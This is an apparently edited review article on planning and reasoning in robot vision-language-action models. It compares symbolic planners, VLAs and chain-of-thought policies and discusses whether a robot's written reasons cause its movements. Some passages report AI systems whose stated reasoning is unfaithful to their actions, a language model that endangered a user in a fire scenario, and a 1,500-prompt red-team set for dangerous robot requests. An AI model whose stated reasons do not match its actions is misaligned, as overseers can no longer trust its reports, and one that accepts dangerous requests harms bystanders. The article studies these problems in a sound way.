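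The main drawback is the amount of computation required, because the number of combinations grows quickly. Checking the agent's actual program is also much slower than checking a simplified model of it, but avoids the risk that the model and the program differ. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) notes that engineers can do this work before deployment, so it doesn't slow the robot down. It suggests checking that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its destination, though a lost robot could also satisfy that property. The method is best at finding faults in the decision rules, such as a low-battery rule that overrides the ban on wet floors.

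### Turning an instruction into a plan

Quartey's thesis, dated October 2026, sorts the untested assumptions into three kinds: that the robot understood what the user meant, that its actions had the intended effects, and that its internal model of the world still matches reality. It presents a system for each.

In LIMP, the robot begins with images and a geometric map of a building, but no labels. A language model translates the user's instruction into a temporal logic formula, including nested descriptions such as "the yellow cabinet above the fridge that is next to the stove". Vision models then search the images for only the objects the instruction mentions. Geometric tests for relations such as "above", "between" and "in front of" eliminate the wrong candidates. The planner converts the formula into an automaton and treats regions the robot must avoid as obstacles. Before the robot moves,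 the user can read the interpretation in English and correct it.

Quartey and his co-authors tested LIMP on 150 instructions in five real environments. They compared it with NLMap-SayCan, in which a language model chooses a sequence of skills, and Code as Policies, in which a language model writes a program. All three used the same language model, and the other two also had LIMP's object-finding module and path planner, so differences in the results mainly reflect how each system represents the task. The table gives the share of instructions for which each system's plan met every requirement, with overall figures calculated from the separate results.

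| Type of instruction | LIMP | NLMap-SayCan | Code as Policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed object descriptions (24) | 79% | 75% | 46% |
| Indirect or complex language (25) | 76% | 96% | 68% |
| Simple phrasing (25) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Complex order and avoidance (37) | 65% | 35% | 38% |
| Spatial descriptions with order and avoidance (39) | 79% | 38% | 38% |
| All 150 | 79% | 63% | 55% |

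Temporal logic helped most where order and avoidance mattered, as in the request about the wet floor. It didn't help when a user mentioned liking fruit and asked for something enjoyable on the yellow sofa, because the robot had to guess what the user would enjoy. LIMP did worse than NLMap-SayCan on such requests.

These percentages count correct plans rather than completed deliveries, and they exclude corrections by users. In the last group of instructions, LIMP got the order of steps right 92% of the time but produced a fully correct plan only 79% of the time. Errors in its object-finding module come mainly from misidentified objects. Users can view the chosen objects in three dimensions, but they could not correct a wrong one in the tested system.

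### Keeping the map current

LIMP assumes that nothing in the building moves. When the robot carries the book from the table to the sofa, its map becomes wrong, and if the owner then asks for the book, the robot will look on the table.

REALM updates the map after each planned action. It stores the scene as millions of small coloured blobs, called Gaussians, which software can render as an image from any viewpoint. When a plan moves an object, REALM moves that object's blobs to the planned position and fills in the background the object had hidden. It then builds the map for the next instruction from the updated scene.

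In the test, the first instruction moved a blue ball from under a garden table to a spot beside a conifer, and the second moved it onto the table. The scene contained about 6.1 million blobs, of which 254 belonged to the ball. An earlier selection rule had assigned it 724, including bits of table and ground that would have moved with it. When REALM searched the updated scene for the second instruction, it found the ball within two centimetres of the predicted position and 3.7 metres from its original position.

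This result shows that the updated map was internally consistent, but not that it was accurate. The garden was real, but the robot's movements were simulated, and an image-generation model produced the "after" pictures to fit the predicted position. The update also keeps a moved object at its planned position and uses the pictures only to adjust the object's appearance and the exposed background. If a real robot dropped the ball halfway, REALM would need another way to correct the ball's position. Quartey acknowledges that physical observations would have to correct the map after a failed grasp or a slip, or when something changes independently of the robot, such as a floor drying.

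### Skills that report their effects

PACTS, the thesis's method for checking whether an action worked, trains skills to output predicates as well as movements. As the robot reaches for the book, the skill predicts whether holding(book) will be true at each of the next few moments. One network generates both the movements and the predictions so that they match. With separate networks, one might generate a grasp from the left while the other predicts the result of a grasp from the right. The planner uses the predictions to decide when a skill has finished and whether to replan.

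In a simulated two-dimensional task, the robot had to press a button to open a barrier and push two blocks through. With one common network design, the PACTS policy averaged the maximum reward of 1.00, compared with 0.83 for a policy that output only movements. Each reward figure comes from only seven runs. PACTS predicted predicates with 94% accuracy, compared with 79% for a separate predictor. On two more realistic simulated tasks, in a kitchen and making coffee, PACTS predicted predicates more accurately in two of four network designs and less accurately in the other two.

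PACTS also let the planner recover from interference. When the experimenters closed the barrier during a job, the predictions changed, and the planner inserted a step to reopen it. A real robot used the same approach to pack coloured cubes, but Quartey reports this only as a qualitative demonstration.

New camera images update the predictions at every step, but the same network chooses the movement and predicts its result, so the predictions are not independent evidence that an action worked. A blind spot in the network could affect both. If the network can't distinguish a book in the hand from a book just behind it, it may report a successful grasp and let the planner continue. People still have to write the predicates and action models. Quartey leaves combining the three systems on one physical robot to future work.

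### Planners and VLAs on the same task

The most direct comparison of the two architectures is *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026), from Matthias Scheutz's group at Tufts University. In the study, a simulated robot arm plays Towers of Hanoi with blocks. It must move a stack from one platform to another, one block at a time, without putting a larger block on a smaller one.

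One system combined a symbolic planner with learned skills. The other two were versions of π0, each fine-tuned on Towers of Hanoi. One of these received the single instruction "Play Towers of Hanoi", and the other received a correct command for each step.

| | Planner with learned skills | π0, one instruction | π0, step-by-step commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving one block | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
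| Three blocks (7 moves) | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four blocks (15 moves), not in the training data | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Demonstrations | 50 of moving single blocks | 300 of the game | 300 of the game |
| Training time | 34 minutes | about 40 hours | about 40 hours |
| Training energy | 0.85 MJ | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ |

The planner-based system needed less data but took more work to build. A person labelled the states that linked its demonstrations, and software inferred the rules of the game from those links. The team also trained an object detector for the blocks, a program to estimate their positions, and a separate policy for each skill. π0 needed only demonstrations and natural-language commands, but it started from a model that had already been trained on a large robot dataset. The energy figures include π0's fine-tuning but not this earlier training.

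Better planning may explain little of the difference in the three-block game. If moves were independent, the three systems would be expected to finish about 93%, 38% and 3% of games, based on their single-move success rates. They actually finished 95%, 34% and 0%. Duggan and colleagues also attribute π0's failures mainly to imprecise movement, as the robot often missed a grasp, retried it and missed again. The moves weren't fully independent, since many of π0's failures came early in the game, but more dependable grasping could account for most of the gap.

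The structure of the task mattered more with four blocks. By the same arithmetic, π0 with one instruction should have finished about 12% of games. It finished none, because it began the three-block routine it had trained on. The version with step-by-step commands made the same mistake, because a planner can't help a policy that doesn't reliably follow its commands. It was correctly told to put the first block in the middle, but carried it to the right.

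Towers of Hanoi also suits a planner unusually well, because it has fixed rules, a handful of known objects and nothing hidden. The study tested one VLA with default training settings, and newer models might move the blocks more precisely. The study's results apply best to jobs with a strict procedure, such as assembly. They offer little evidence about tasks like folding a shirt, because a shirt's shape is hard to describe in predicates.

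Adding a plan to a VLA has produced smaller gains. *NS-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) splits the instruction into steps and gives the policy only the current one. A pointer tracks progress and moves only forward. Success on a real robot rose from 40% to 60%, and success on LIBERO-Plus rose from 45.4% to 51.8% with few demonstrations. The system also refined its policy through practice, so the gains can't all be attributed to the plan. This pointer may also be a handicap when the robot drops something and has to repeat a step. *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation* (2026) instead uses a graph with branches and a record of completed steps, for jobs such as handling surgical instruments.

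### Who supplies the symbols

The usual objection to symbolic planning is that people can't write models for everything in an open setting. A home contains thousands of objects, and new ones arrive every week. A planner with no predicate for "wet" can't plan around a wet floor, however well it searches.

*Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems* (2025) compared three approaches on ten tasks. A symbolic planner alone completed three. It failed, for example, when the instruction hinted that a person nearby knew something about the bag it had to move. A language model choosing its own actions completed five. A combination of the two completed all ten, including three that neither had completed alone. Ten tasks are too few to estimate success rates precisely.

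The main reply to the objection is that foundation models can supply the symbols in such hybrids. LIMP already uses them to identify objects and interpret instructions. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a vision-language model explores the scene and lists the initial facts, and a search then finds a plan under explicit action rules. The search can't choose an action whose preconditions are false. With this method, small open models substantially outperformed larger models that chose actions directly from images.

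Language models can also write the action rules, but this creates a new kind of error. *LOOP* (2025) compares several methods on standard planning problems. A language model that wrote plans alone solved 10% of the problems. When it instead described the problem for a conventional planner, the success rate rose to 55%. Many of the remaining failures came from missing preconditions, incomplete effects and badly formed descriptions of the state. LOOP's own method, which includes correcting such errors, solved 85.8%.

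A badly formed description does little harm, because the planner will usually reject it. A missing precondition is more dangerous. If the model of picking up the book omits the precondition handempty, the planner may produce a plan in which the robot picks up the book while holding a cup of tea. The plan will pass every check, because the checks use the same faulty model. Automatically written rules can therefore undermine the assurance the planner was meant to provide. However, a person can read the rules, unlike a policy's parameters, and correcting one rule corrects every plan that uses it.

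Letting a language model propose a plan is safer when the rules are already known. Duggan and colleagues asked GPT-5 for 50 Towers of Hanoi plans, of which 42 were optimal and eight were invalid. Two much smaller models produced no valid plans. Software with the rules of the game could catch all eight invalid plans before the robot moved, but nobody has an equally complete set of rules for a living room.

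Even a correct description may leave out something important. For the request about the book, LIMP would look for the book, the sofa and the wet floor because the instruction names them, but not for reading glasses lying on the cushion where it plans to put the book. Quartey suggests that failures could prompt a robot to expand its description, for instance by inspecting the surroundings when it repeatedly finds no workable grasp. That would help with a blocked grasp, but it wouldn't protect the glasses, because the robot would detect no failure until it had broken them.

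## Robots that reason in words before they act

A vision-language-action model can describe the scene in words before it moves, in text called an embodied chain of thought. The description might mention reading glasses on a sofa even if nobody wrote a predicate for them, and it needs no hand-written action models. But no rules guarantee that the description is correct or that the robot will act on it.

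### From an instruction to a movement

A VLA that reasons in words generates text first and then the action, as one sequence in which each new item can depend on everything before it. Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained OpenVLA to write a fixed series of notes that begin with the whole task and end with positions in the image. Here is an invented example for a kitchen robot with the instruction "put the blue mug in the sink":

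| Part | Output |
|---|---|
| Task | Put the blue mug in the sink. |
| Plan | Move to the mug, grasp it, move to the sink, lower it, let go. |
| Subtask | The hand is empty, so move to the mug. |
| Movement | The mug is to the left of the hand and below it, so move left and down. |
| Hand position | (142, 88) |
| Objects | Blue mug from (60, 120) to (95, 170); sink from (180, 60) to (250, 140) |
| Action | Seven coded values for the hand's movement, rotation and grip |

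The number pairs are pixel positions in the camera image. The robot makes the small movement, takes a new image and repeats the process. Once the robot is holding the mug, the subtask should change to moving to the sink.

If $r$ is the text, $a$ the action, $o$ the images and $\ell$ the instruction, the model's probability of producing a particular text and action is

$$P(r, a \mid o, \ell) = P(r \mid o, \ell)\;P(a \mid r, o, \ell)$$

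The last factor still contains $o$ and $\ell$, so the network can use the image and the instruction directly when it produces the action. It could write "move left" and then move right. Only experiments that alter the text can show whether the text causes the action.

The origin of the training text is another reason for caution. Zawalski and colleagues used software to add the notes to 60,000 existing demonstrations. One model described each scene, another located the objects, and a program turned the recorded movements into phrases such as "move left". A language model then wrote a plan and subtasks to fit this information. The notes are therefore a plausible account of what the operator was doing, but the software had no access to the operator's reasons.

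### One model or two

In that design, one network writes the text and produces the action. Developers can also split the work between two models. A language model that can process images tracks the task and sends short instructions to a separate policy, which carries them out.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a system in which one model directs a second, the policy, which controls the robot and writes out its own steps before acting. If the user asks the robot to pack a suitcase for London, the directing model checks the itinerary and the weather forecast, then instructs the policy to pack the rain jacket. The policy breaks this into shorter steps, such as picking up the jacket from the wardrobe, and can describe individual arm movements before making them. In one test, a humanoid was packing a bag when a water bottle slipped from its right hand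 and landed near its left. The policy then wrote a new step, to pick up the bottle with the left hand.

On eight long tasks, the policy reasoning alone achieved average progress scores of up to 44%, while the two models together often came close to 80%, with credit given for partly finished tasks. The pair also had advantages besides the division of labour, because the directing model is larger and could search the web, which three of the tasks required.

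The two designs differ in what an outsider can learn from the text. With two models, the policy receives the directing model's words as its instruction, though it may not follow them, as happened with π0 in Towers of Hanoi. With one model, the policy has the user's original instruction and may not need the text it writes.

Google has kept the two-part design. Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* reports that Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, combines a vision-language model with two VLAs that control the body and hands. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, present its directing model as an advance in using tools and coordinating several robots. Digital Trends' *Google’s new AI gives robots better balance, smarter hands, and teamwork capabilities* reports that it can also keep track of tasks lasting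 several minutes.

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the next version in November. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) reports that humanoids running it picked loose parts from bins at two Mercedes-Benz plants and arranged them on trays in the order the assembly line needed, with a 96% success rate. A reasoning model followed the workflow while an action model moved the arms and hands. The 96% is a company figure, and there is no matching figure for the same robots without the reasoning model, so it doesn't show how much the reasoning contributed.

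### How much reasoning improved success in 2024

Zawalski and colleagues made a more controlled comparison. They trained versions of OpenVLA on the same robot demonstrations, with and without the added text, and ran 314 real-robot trials of each. Many of the tasks involved unfamiliar objects, spatial relations or new kinds of instruction.

| | Familiar camera view | New camera view |
|---|---|---|
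| No reasoning | 44% | 30% |
| Subtask reasoning only | 48% | 48% |
| Full reasoning, with movements and positions | 66% | 64% |

Full reasoning raised success by 22 percentage points with the familiar view and by 34 with the new one. With the familiar view, reasoning about subtasks alone added four points, which could be due to chance, so nearly all of the gain came from connecting the text to the scene. With the new view, reasoning about subtasks and connecting the text to the scene each contributed about half of the gain.

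Reasoning also lowered the success rate on some tasks. With the familiar view, the model without reasoning put a mushroom in a tall cup in 80% of attempts, while the full reasoning model succeeded in only 30%. Each task had few trials, but a drop that large suggests that a higher average can hide losses on particular tasks.

### Why training on reasoning helps

Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, set out three possible explanations for such gains:

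- Learning to write the text may teach the network to represent useful features, such as where the mug is. The benefit would then remain even if the robot wrote nothing while working.
- The text may act as a learning aid. The network could first learn the easy link from "move left" to a leftward action, then the harder link from images to actions.
- The extra text may simply give the network more computation before it has to act.

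To separate these explanations, they trained several variants on the same demonstrations. In *reasoning pre-training*, the model first learns only to write the reasoning, then only to act. In *reasoning dropout*, it learns to write the reasoning and then act, but some examples, chosen at random, omit the reasoning so the robot can also work without it. *Co-training* mixes reasoning examples and action examples in the same training run. *Scaffolding* supplies the reasoning as an input during training without teaching the model to write it. A final variant replaces the reasoning with meaningless filler, which adds computation but no information.

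The simulated results below are averages over three versions of LIBERO-90, a set of 90 LIBERO tasks. One is the standard version, and in the two harder ones the objects start in different places or extra objects clutter the scene. Each policy ran 13,500 simulated episodes, and four policies also ran 111 trials each on a real arm.

| Variant | Writes reasoning while working | LIBERO-90 | Real robot |
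|---|---|---|---|
| Standard VLA | No | 67.4% | 50.5% |
| Full reasoning | Yes | 76.6% | 77.5% |
| Reasoning dropout | No | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| Reasoning pre-training | No | 72.8% | 69.4% |
| Scaffolding | No | 70.3% | not tested |
| Co-training | No | 69.3% | not tested |
| Filler | Filler only | 63.4% to 63.9% | not tested |

Filler lowered success, which is evidence against the third explanation, at least for the small model tested. Scaffolding helped a little, so the second explanation may be partly right. The first has the most support, because pre-training and dropout both produced large gains in policies that generated no written reasoning during tasks.

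In simulation, reasoning dropout kept almost all of the nine-point gain from full reasoning. On the real robot, pre-training kept 19 of the 27 points, and the remaining difference is small enough to be due to chance. When a robot that reasons in words outperforms one that doesn't, this is therefore evidence that the training was useful, but it doesn't show that the robot is using the words it writes during the task. Chen and colleagues also show traces with incorrect or invented details from attempts that succeeded.

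The text did seem to matter for some of the real tasks. Dropout kept only ten of the 27 points there, a shortfall too large to be explained by chance. Robots that wrote no reasoning picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle more often. When the robot had to reach for a named item such as a wrench or a ketchup bottle, full reasoning succeeded in 67% of trials, dropout in 22% and pre-training in none. But pre-training did better than full reasoning at placing objects to the left or right of others. Chen and colleagues suggest that LIBERO's 90 tasks are similar enough for a model to absorb the reasoning during training, while more varied tasks leave more for it to work out during the task itself.

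Google's results were similar for longer tasks. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, turning on the policy's reasoning clearly improved its progress on multi-step tasks, such as sorting clothes by colour. The comparison used the same trained model with and without reasoning, so training alone can't explain the difference. However, a model trained to write before acting may be at a disadvantage when it can't write.

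### The cost in time

Language models generate text one *token*, or word fragment, at a time. OpenVLA needs seven tokens for an action, while Zawalski and colleagues' version needs about 350 because of the reasoning. On one graphics card, Chen and colleagues measured three to four actions per second without reasoning and one action every two to three seconds with it. A much more powerful card with optimised software produced about one action per second with reasoning.

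A mug sliding along the table at ten centimetres per second moves about three centimetres between the faster policy's decisions. If a policy decides once a second, the mug moves ten centimetres between decisions, which is more than enough for the hand to miss.

A robot can save time by reusing text that is still valid, since a network reads existing text much faster than it generates new text. Zawalski and colleagues kept the high-level reasoning fixed for five steps at a time, which made the robot 24% faster. Running two copies of the model in parallel, one updating the plan while the other acted on the latest version, made the robot 40% faster but doubled the computing power required. Neither method reduced success in a test of 25 trials, though a moderate loss could easily go undetected in so few trials.

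Keeping the object positions fixed between updates made the reasoning 30% to 50% faster. This version succeeded in 60% of its 106 trials, compared with 69% of 106 for the original model. The difference could be due to chance, but reusing positions is risky when someone may move an object.

Separating the directing model from the policy also lets a robot keep moving while the slower directing model works, but that model's answers can arrive too late. It might report that a mug is in the robot's hand a second after the mug has slipped out. To measure this problem, the Gemini Robotics Team tested whether models could tell from robot video if a task had succeeded, and scored each moment using the latest answer that would have arrived by then. Slow models had trouble because their answers were often out of date.

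These delays still affect recent systems. At the launch of Gemini Robotics 2, Google DeepMind's Kanishka Rao said that robots move slowly partly because they have to stop and think about their next movement, according to XYZ's *Google zaprezentował nowy model Gemini AI. Stworzony specjalnie dla robotów*. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, which adds to the delay. With reasoning dropout or pre-training, a robot acts at the speed of an ordinary VLA, but it produces no text for anyone to read.

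### Reasoning in numbers instead of words

*Latent reasoning* keeps an intermediate step but represents it as numbers inside the network instead of words. In *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) argue that words are poorly suited to controlling movement. A step such as "put the mug in the sink" lasts many seconds, so it gives little guidance on what the arm should do in the next half-second. Words also can't easily express the exact angle at which the fingers should meet a handle.

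The model forms up to two "thoughts", compresses each into 128 numbers, and uses these numbers to predict the next 16 actions. During training, a second copy of the model, whose parameters are a running average of the first copy's, must also predict the correct actions from the same numbers. This makes the first copy less likely to encode thoughts in a way that only it can use.

Wu and colleagues compared the model with π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, another altered version of LIBERO. When objects had moved, the model succeeded 39.3% of the time on average, compared with 26.8% for π0.5. When the task itself had changed, it succeeded 37.1% of the time, compared with 24.8%. The two models differed little when only the objects' appearance or the wording changed, as both already succeeded about 85% to 95% of the time. The method therefore helped with π0.5's known tendency to reach for an object's old position,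 but most attempts with moved objects still failed.

The model also completed more subtasks than π0.5 on two real robots, by a reported 40% on one and 26% on the other. On the first robot, its subtask success rate ranged from 22.5% for transferring cutlery to 95% for sorting clothes, with only ten episodes per task.

The drawback is that people cannot read the reasoning, although engineers can plot the numbers and look for patterns. In one run, someone threw a pair of green socks from the robot's left to its right while it was reaching for them, and the numbers shifted towards the pattern seen in runs where the socks had started on the right. This suggests that the numbers track the target, but interpreting them required comparison with other runs. An owner could not tell from two lists of 128 numbers whether the robot had noticed the reading glasses. Wu and colleagues call the reasoning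 "verifiable", meaning that another copy of the model can use it, which is a weaker property than a person being able to check it.

### Where language-model planners go wrong

A readable plan can still be a bad one. *Before We Trust Them* (Han, Seo and colleagues, 2026), an AAAI symposium paper, tested language models on decisions a navigating robot might face. The models drew routes on maps made of text symbols, worked out directions from written instructions or images, and chose where to go in a fire. No robot moved in these tests. Each model attempted each task 100 times.

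| Task | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route on an easy map | 100% | 66% | 100% |
| Route on a hard map | 0% | 73% | 100% |
| Route with unknown squares in the way | 0% | 56% | 93% |
| Final direction after a long list of turns | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Direction of a turn shown in five images | 53% | 51% | 64% |
| Fire evacuation with a distraction | 100% | 67% | 100% |

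Gemini 2.0 Flash solved the easy map every time but never solved the hard one, so its success on simple routes would not have predicted the failure. Weaker models also dropped or rearranged squares as they copied the map. Every model struggled with the image task, and many tended to answer "right" whichever way the camera had turned.

In the fire task, each model had to choose among four directions. In the harder version, the user's important thesis materials were elsewhere in the building. Gemini 2.5 Flash sent the user to fetch them in 32 of 100 runs, and in one more run it chose a server room that appeared only among the answer options. The older Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the exit every time.

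The newer model was therefore less reliable on a decision that could lead to a death, although it was much better at hard maps and lists of turns. Han and colleagues suggest that later training may have eroded the older model's safer behaviour, but they did not test this. The result comes from one prompt repeated 100 times, so it shows how consistently each model answered that prompt but is weak evidence of how they handle fires in general. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones. Developers who replace a robot's planner need to repeat the safety tests, even if the new model scores higher overall.

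Some of GPT-5's failed routes included diagonal moves, which the instructions prohibited, and a simple program could reject those before a robot moved. The same program would accept a route to the thesis materials because the route itself is valid. Catching that error requires a rule about which goals take priority in a fire, and someone has to think of the rule in advance.

Planning errors also matter when a robot carries out the plan. The Gemini Robotics Team compared two directing models that used the same policy, and sorted the failures on long tasks by cause:

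| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash directing | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 directing |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Ending a step too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Policy unable to complete the step | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

The second model had extra training in physical reasoning, and most of the improvement came from better plans. Planning was the largest source of failure with the general-purpose model, but with the specialised model the policy failed as often as the plan did. Better planning alone could therefore remove fewer than half of the remaining failures.

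Planners can also accept requests that they should refuse. Google DeepMind released a set of 1,500 prompts designed to get a robot to do something dangerous. UA.News reports that, by the company's own figures, Gemini Robotics ER 2 scored 73.5% for safety, while a system using the larger and more capable Gemini 4 Argon scored 98.8%. Even with the safer system, if each attempt had an independent 1.2% chance of success, someone who tried 100 different prompts would have about a 70% chance of getting at least one accepted.

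## Whether a robot's stated reasons determine what it does

Suppose the kitchen robot writes "The mug is full, so keep it upright" and then carries the mug to the sink without spilling anything. Its owner would naturally take the sentence as the reason for the careful movement. But the robot might have moved the same way if it had written nothing, or if it had written that the mug was empty. Three questions need separate answers:

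- Does reasoning in words make the robot succeed more often?
- Does its movement carry out the plan it has written?
- Does the text cause the movement?

Chen and colleagues found that reasoning can raise success, largely through its effect on training. For someone who reads the robot's reasoning to decide whether to let it continue, it matters more whether the robot carries out its stated plan and whether correcting the text changes what the arm does.

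*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning *functional* if it improves performance and *faithful* if it reflects how the policy selects its action. Reasoning can have either property without the other. A robot might handle mugs better after training on descriptions of them, yet ignore the descriptions it produces while working. Another might act on its own mistaken statement that a full mug is empty, and spill the coffee.

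### Testing for cause by changing the text

If the arm moves left after the robot writes "move left", the text may have caused the movement, or the mug's position in the image may have caused both. To find out, a researcher has to change the text, keep the images, the instruction and the network the same, and see whether the movement changes. With $r$ for the original text, $r'$ for the changed text, $a$ for the action, $o$ for the images and $\ell$ for the instruction, the test compares

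$$P(a \mid \text{do}(r), o, \ell) \quad\text{with}\quad P(a \mid \text{do}(r'), o, \ell)$$

The term $\text{do}(r)$ means the researcher sets the text instead of letting the model write it. If the two probabilities are equal for every action, the change had no effect in that situation.

Foutter and colleagues propose a strict definition of faithfulness for driving models that write a description of the scene, a justification, and a decision such as "keep lane". In a faithful model, the description affects the decision only through the justification, and the movement depends only on the decision. Replacing "keep lane" with "turn right" must therefore produce a right turn, even if the camera images would otherwise have kept the car in its lane.

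A robot hand could hardly meet this standard. "Grasp the mug" doesn't specify to the millimetre where the fingers should go, so the hand must also use the images. For such robots, faithfulness is better treated as a matter of degree. The useful measurements are how much new text changes the movement and whether the movement changes as the text describes.

Interventions like these are difficult to build into training, so Foutter and colleagues also define a check that needs only the finished output. A judge examines five pairs and gives each a score $c_i$ of 1 if its two parts are consistent and 0 if they are not:

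1. the images and the description
2. the description and the justification
3. the justification and the decision
4. the decision and the movement
5. the justification and the movement

The overall score is the product

$$F = c_1 \times c_2 \times c_3 \times c_4 \times c_5$$

so a single inconsistency makes it zero. A policy that met the strict definition would always score 1 with a perfect judge, because every part would follow from the one before. Passing is therefore necessary for faithfulness, but it is not sufficient. A policy could choose its movement directly from the images and write a matching account, much as a passenger can correctly describe every turn without touching the steering wheel.

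### When the plan is right and the movement is wrong

Some robots do not even do what they have written. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned π0 to alternate between writing a short plan and moving. On the ten long LIBERO tasks it had trained on, its plans were always correct, and most failures came from movements that did not achieve them. In one example, the plan was to pick up the soup, but the arm grasped the cream cheese.

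Their remedy, SEAL, works without retraining the policy. It relies on π0's ability to generate a different movement each time it runs. When the policy writes a new step, SEAL samples ten action sequences and simulates where each would lead. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can process images, compares the predicted final image with the written step. The robot then carries out the first sequence that GPT-4o accepts.

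With SEAL, the policy succeeded in 94% to 97% of trials on familiar tasks, where Wu and colleagues estimated the benefit of the check at 8%. Success stayed above 91% when they reworded the instructions or described the objects differently. A new camera position and background reduced it to 45%, still more than 17 points above the next-best method. On tasks that combined familiar steps in new ways, choosing among ten candidates instead of accepting a single one improved success by 15%.

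Simple probability explains both the gains and their limit. If each candidate carries out the plan with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $K$ candidates does so is

$$1 - (1 - q)^K$$

When $q = 30\%$, ten candidates give a 97% chance that at least one is good, but when $q = 1\%$, the chance is only about 10%. Actual candidates come from the same network and tend to make the same mistakes, so the benefit will usually be smaller than the formula predicts.

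All of these results come from simulation, and SEAL predicted outcomes with copies of the simulator that ran the test. Its predictions were therefore far more accurate than a kitchen robot's would be for a full mug or a crumpled towel. A physical robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital copy of them. GPT-4o can also misjudge fine contact between the gripper and an object, or scenes where something blocks the view.

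Wu and colleagues call the problem a lack of faithfulness, but by faithfulness they mean agreement between the plan and its outcome. SEAL uses the plan to choose among candidate movements, so the text does influence what the robot does, even if the plan had little effect on which candidates the network generated. If the plan is a bad one, such as putting the chicken on the shoe rack, SEAL will still favour the movement that carries it out.

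### Correct reasoning under a wrong instruction

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, directly tested whether a robot's stated reasons affect its actions in manipulation tasks. They used DeepThinkVLA, a policy that writes a few sentences about the scene and the next movement before each group of ten actions. They ran it on LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten LIBERO tasks that share a single scene, so the robot has to rely on the user's words to identify the task.

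The policy ran 600 episodes under each condition, 60 per task. In one condition, the instruction named the wrong object, and the policy generated its reasoning from that instruction. In another, the instruction also named the wrong object, but the policy received the reasoning it would have generated for the correct instruction.

| Instruction | Reasoning | Success at the original task |
|---|---|---|
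| Correct | Written from the correct instruction | 97.3% |
| Wrong | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong | Correct reasoning restored | 59.3% |

Restoring the correct reasoning recovered 47.8 percentage points of the success rate. Success rose on all ten tasks, by 10 to 87 points. The instruction and starting positions were the same in both conditions, so the improvement is strong evidence that the policy's actions depend on what its text means.

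Success was still 38.0 points below that of the clean runs. Trinh and colleagues had predicted a shortfall of 5 to 15 points, so the text controlled the arm less fully than they expected. DeepThinkVLA still receives the instruction when it generates its actions, and the wrong instruction may have directed the arm towards another object. The contradiction between the instruction and the restored reasoning may also have disrupted the policy, and so may small differences in how the software supplied the restored text. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also can't show how much of the recovery came from adding correct reasoning and how much from removing wrong reasoning. Measuring that would require a run with no reasoning.

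This result comes from one policy on ten simulated tasks, and other policies may depend more or less on the text. Trinh and colleagues cite a test in which another policy, GraspVLA, received reasoning that did not match its instruction. It completed the task described in the reasoning 94% of the time and never completed the one in the instruction.

This influence can help a person correct a robot without retraining it. In the 2024 experiments by Zawalski and colleagues, rewriting the reasoning once per attempt in response to human feedback raised success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%, according to Trinh and colleagues. If the kitchen robot writes that it will take the mug on the left, for example, its owner could tell it to take the one on the right. The person supplies information that the robot lacked, so the improvement is weak evidence of how much the robot's own text guides it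 when nobody intervenes. Errors in the reasoning also reach the arm, so the reasoning needs the same protection as the instruction itself.

### Four driving models and their reasons

Many tests of whether a robot's stated reasons cause its actions use self-driving cars, because several driving models write a reason before they plan a path. At KAIST, a South Korean university, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four of these models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. AutoVLA and ORION write several lines of analysis or answers to questions. Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5, both from the chip maker NVIDIA, write a single sentence, such as one about slowing down for speed bumps.

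The team changed the stated decision in three different ways and measured how far the planned path moved. A network may react to any new wording, even if the meaning stays the same, so the team also gave each model a paraphrase of its own text. The effect of meaning is the difference between the two responses:

$$\Delta = D(\text{changed meaning}) - D(\text{paraphrase})$$

Here $D$ is the average distance between corresponding points on the new path and the original one. For instance, if a changed decision moved the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moved it by 0.3 metres, the effect of meaning would be 0.6 metres. To compare models, the team divided each effect by the change caused by blanking the cameras.

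The table gives these shares, calculated from the published distances, and how often the unedited text matched the path on whether the car would go left or right.

| Model and set of scenes | Text removed | Meaning changed (average of three edits) | Stated direction matched path |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 3% | 187 of 202 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 5% | 66 of 74 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 2% | too few cases |
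| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 7% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2% | 17% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's stated direction matched its path about nine times in ten, but changing the meaning of its text had little effect on the path. Removing the text or replacing it with meaningless filler had a much larger effect. The path therefore seems to depend more on having ordinary text in the expected place than on what the text means.

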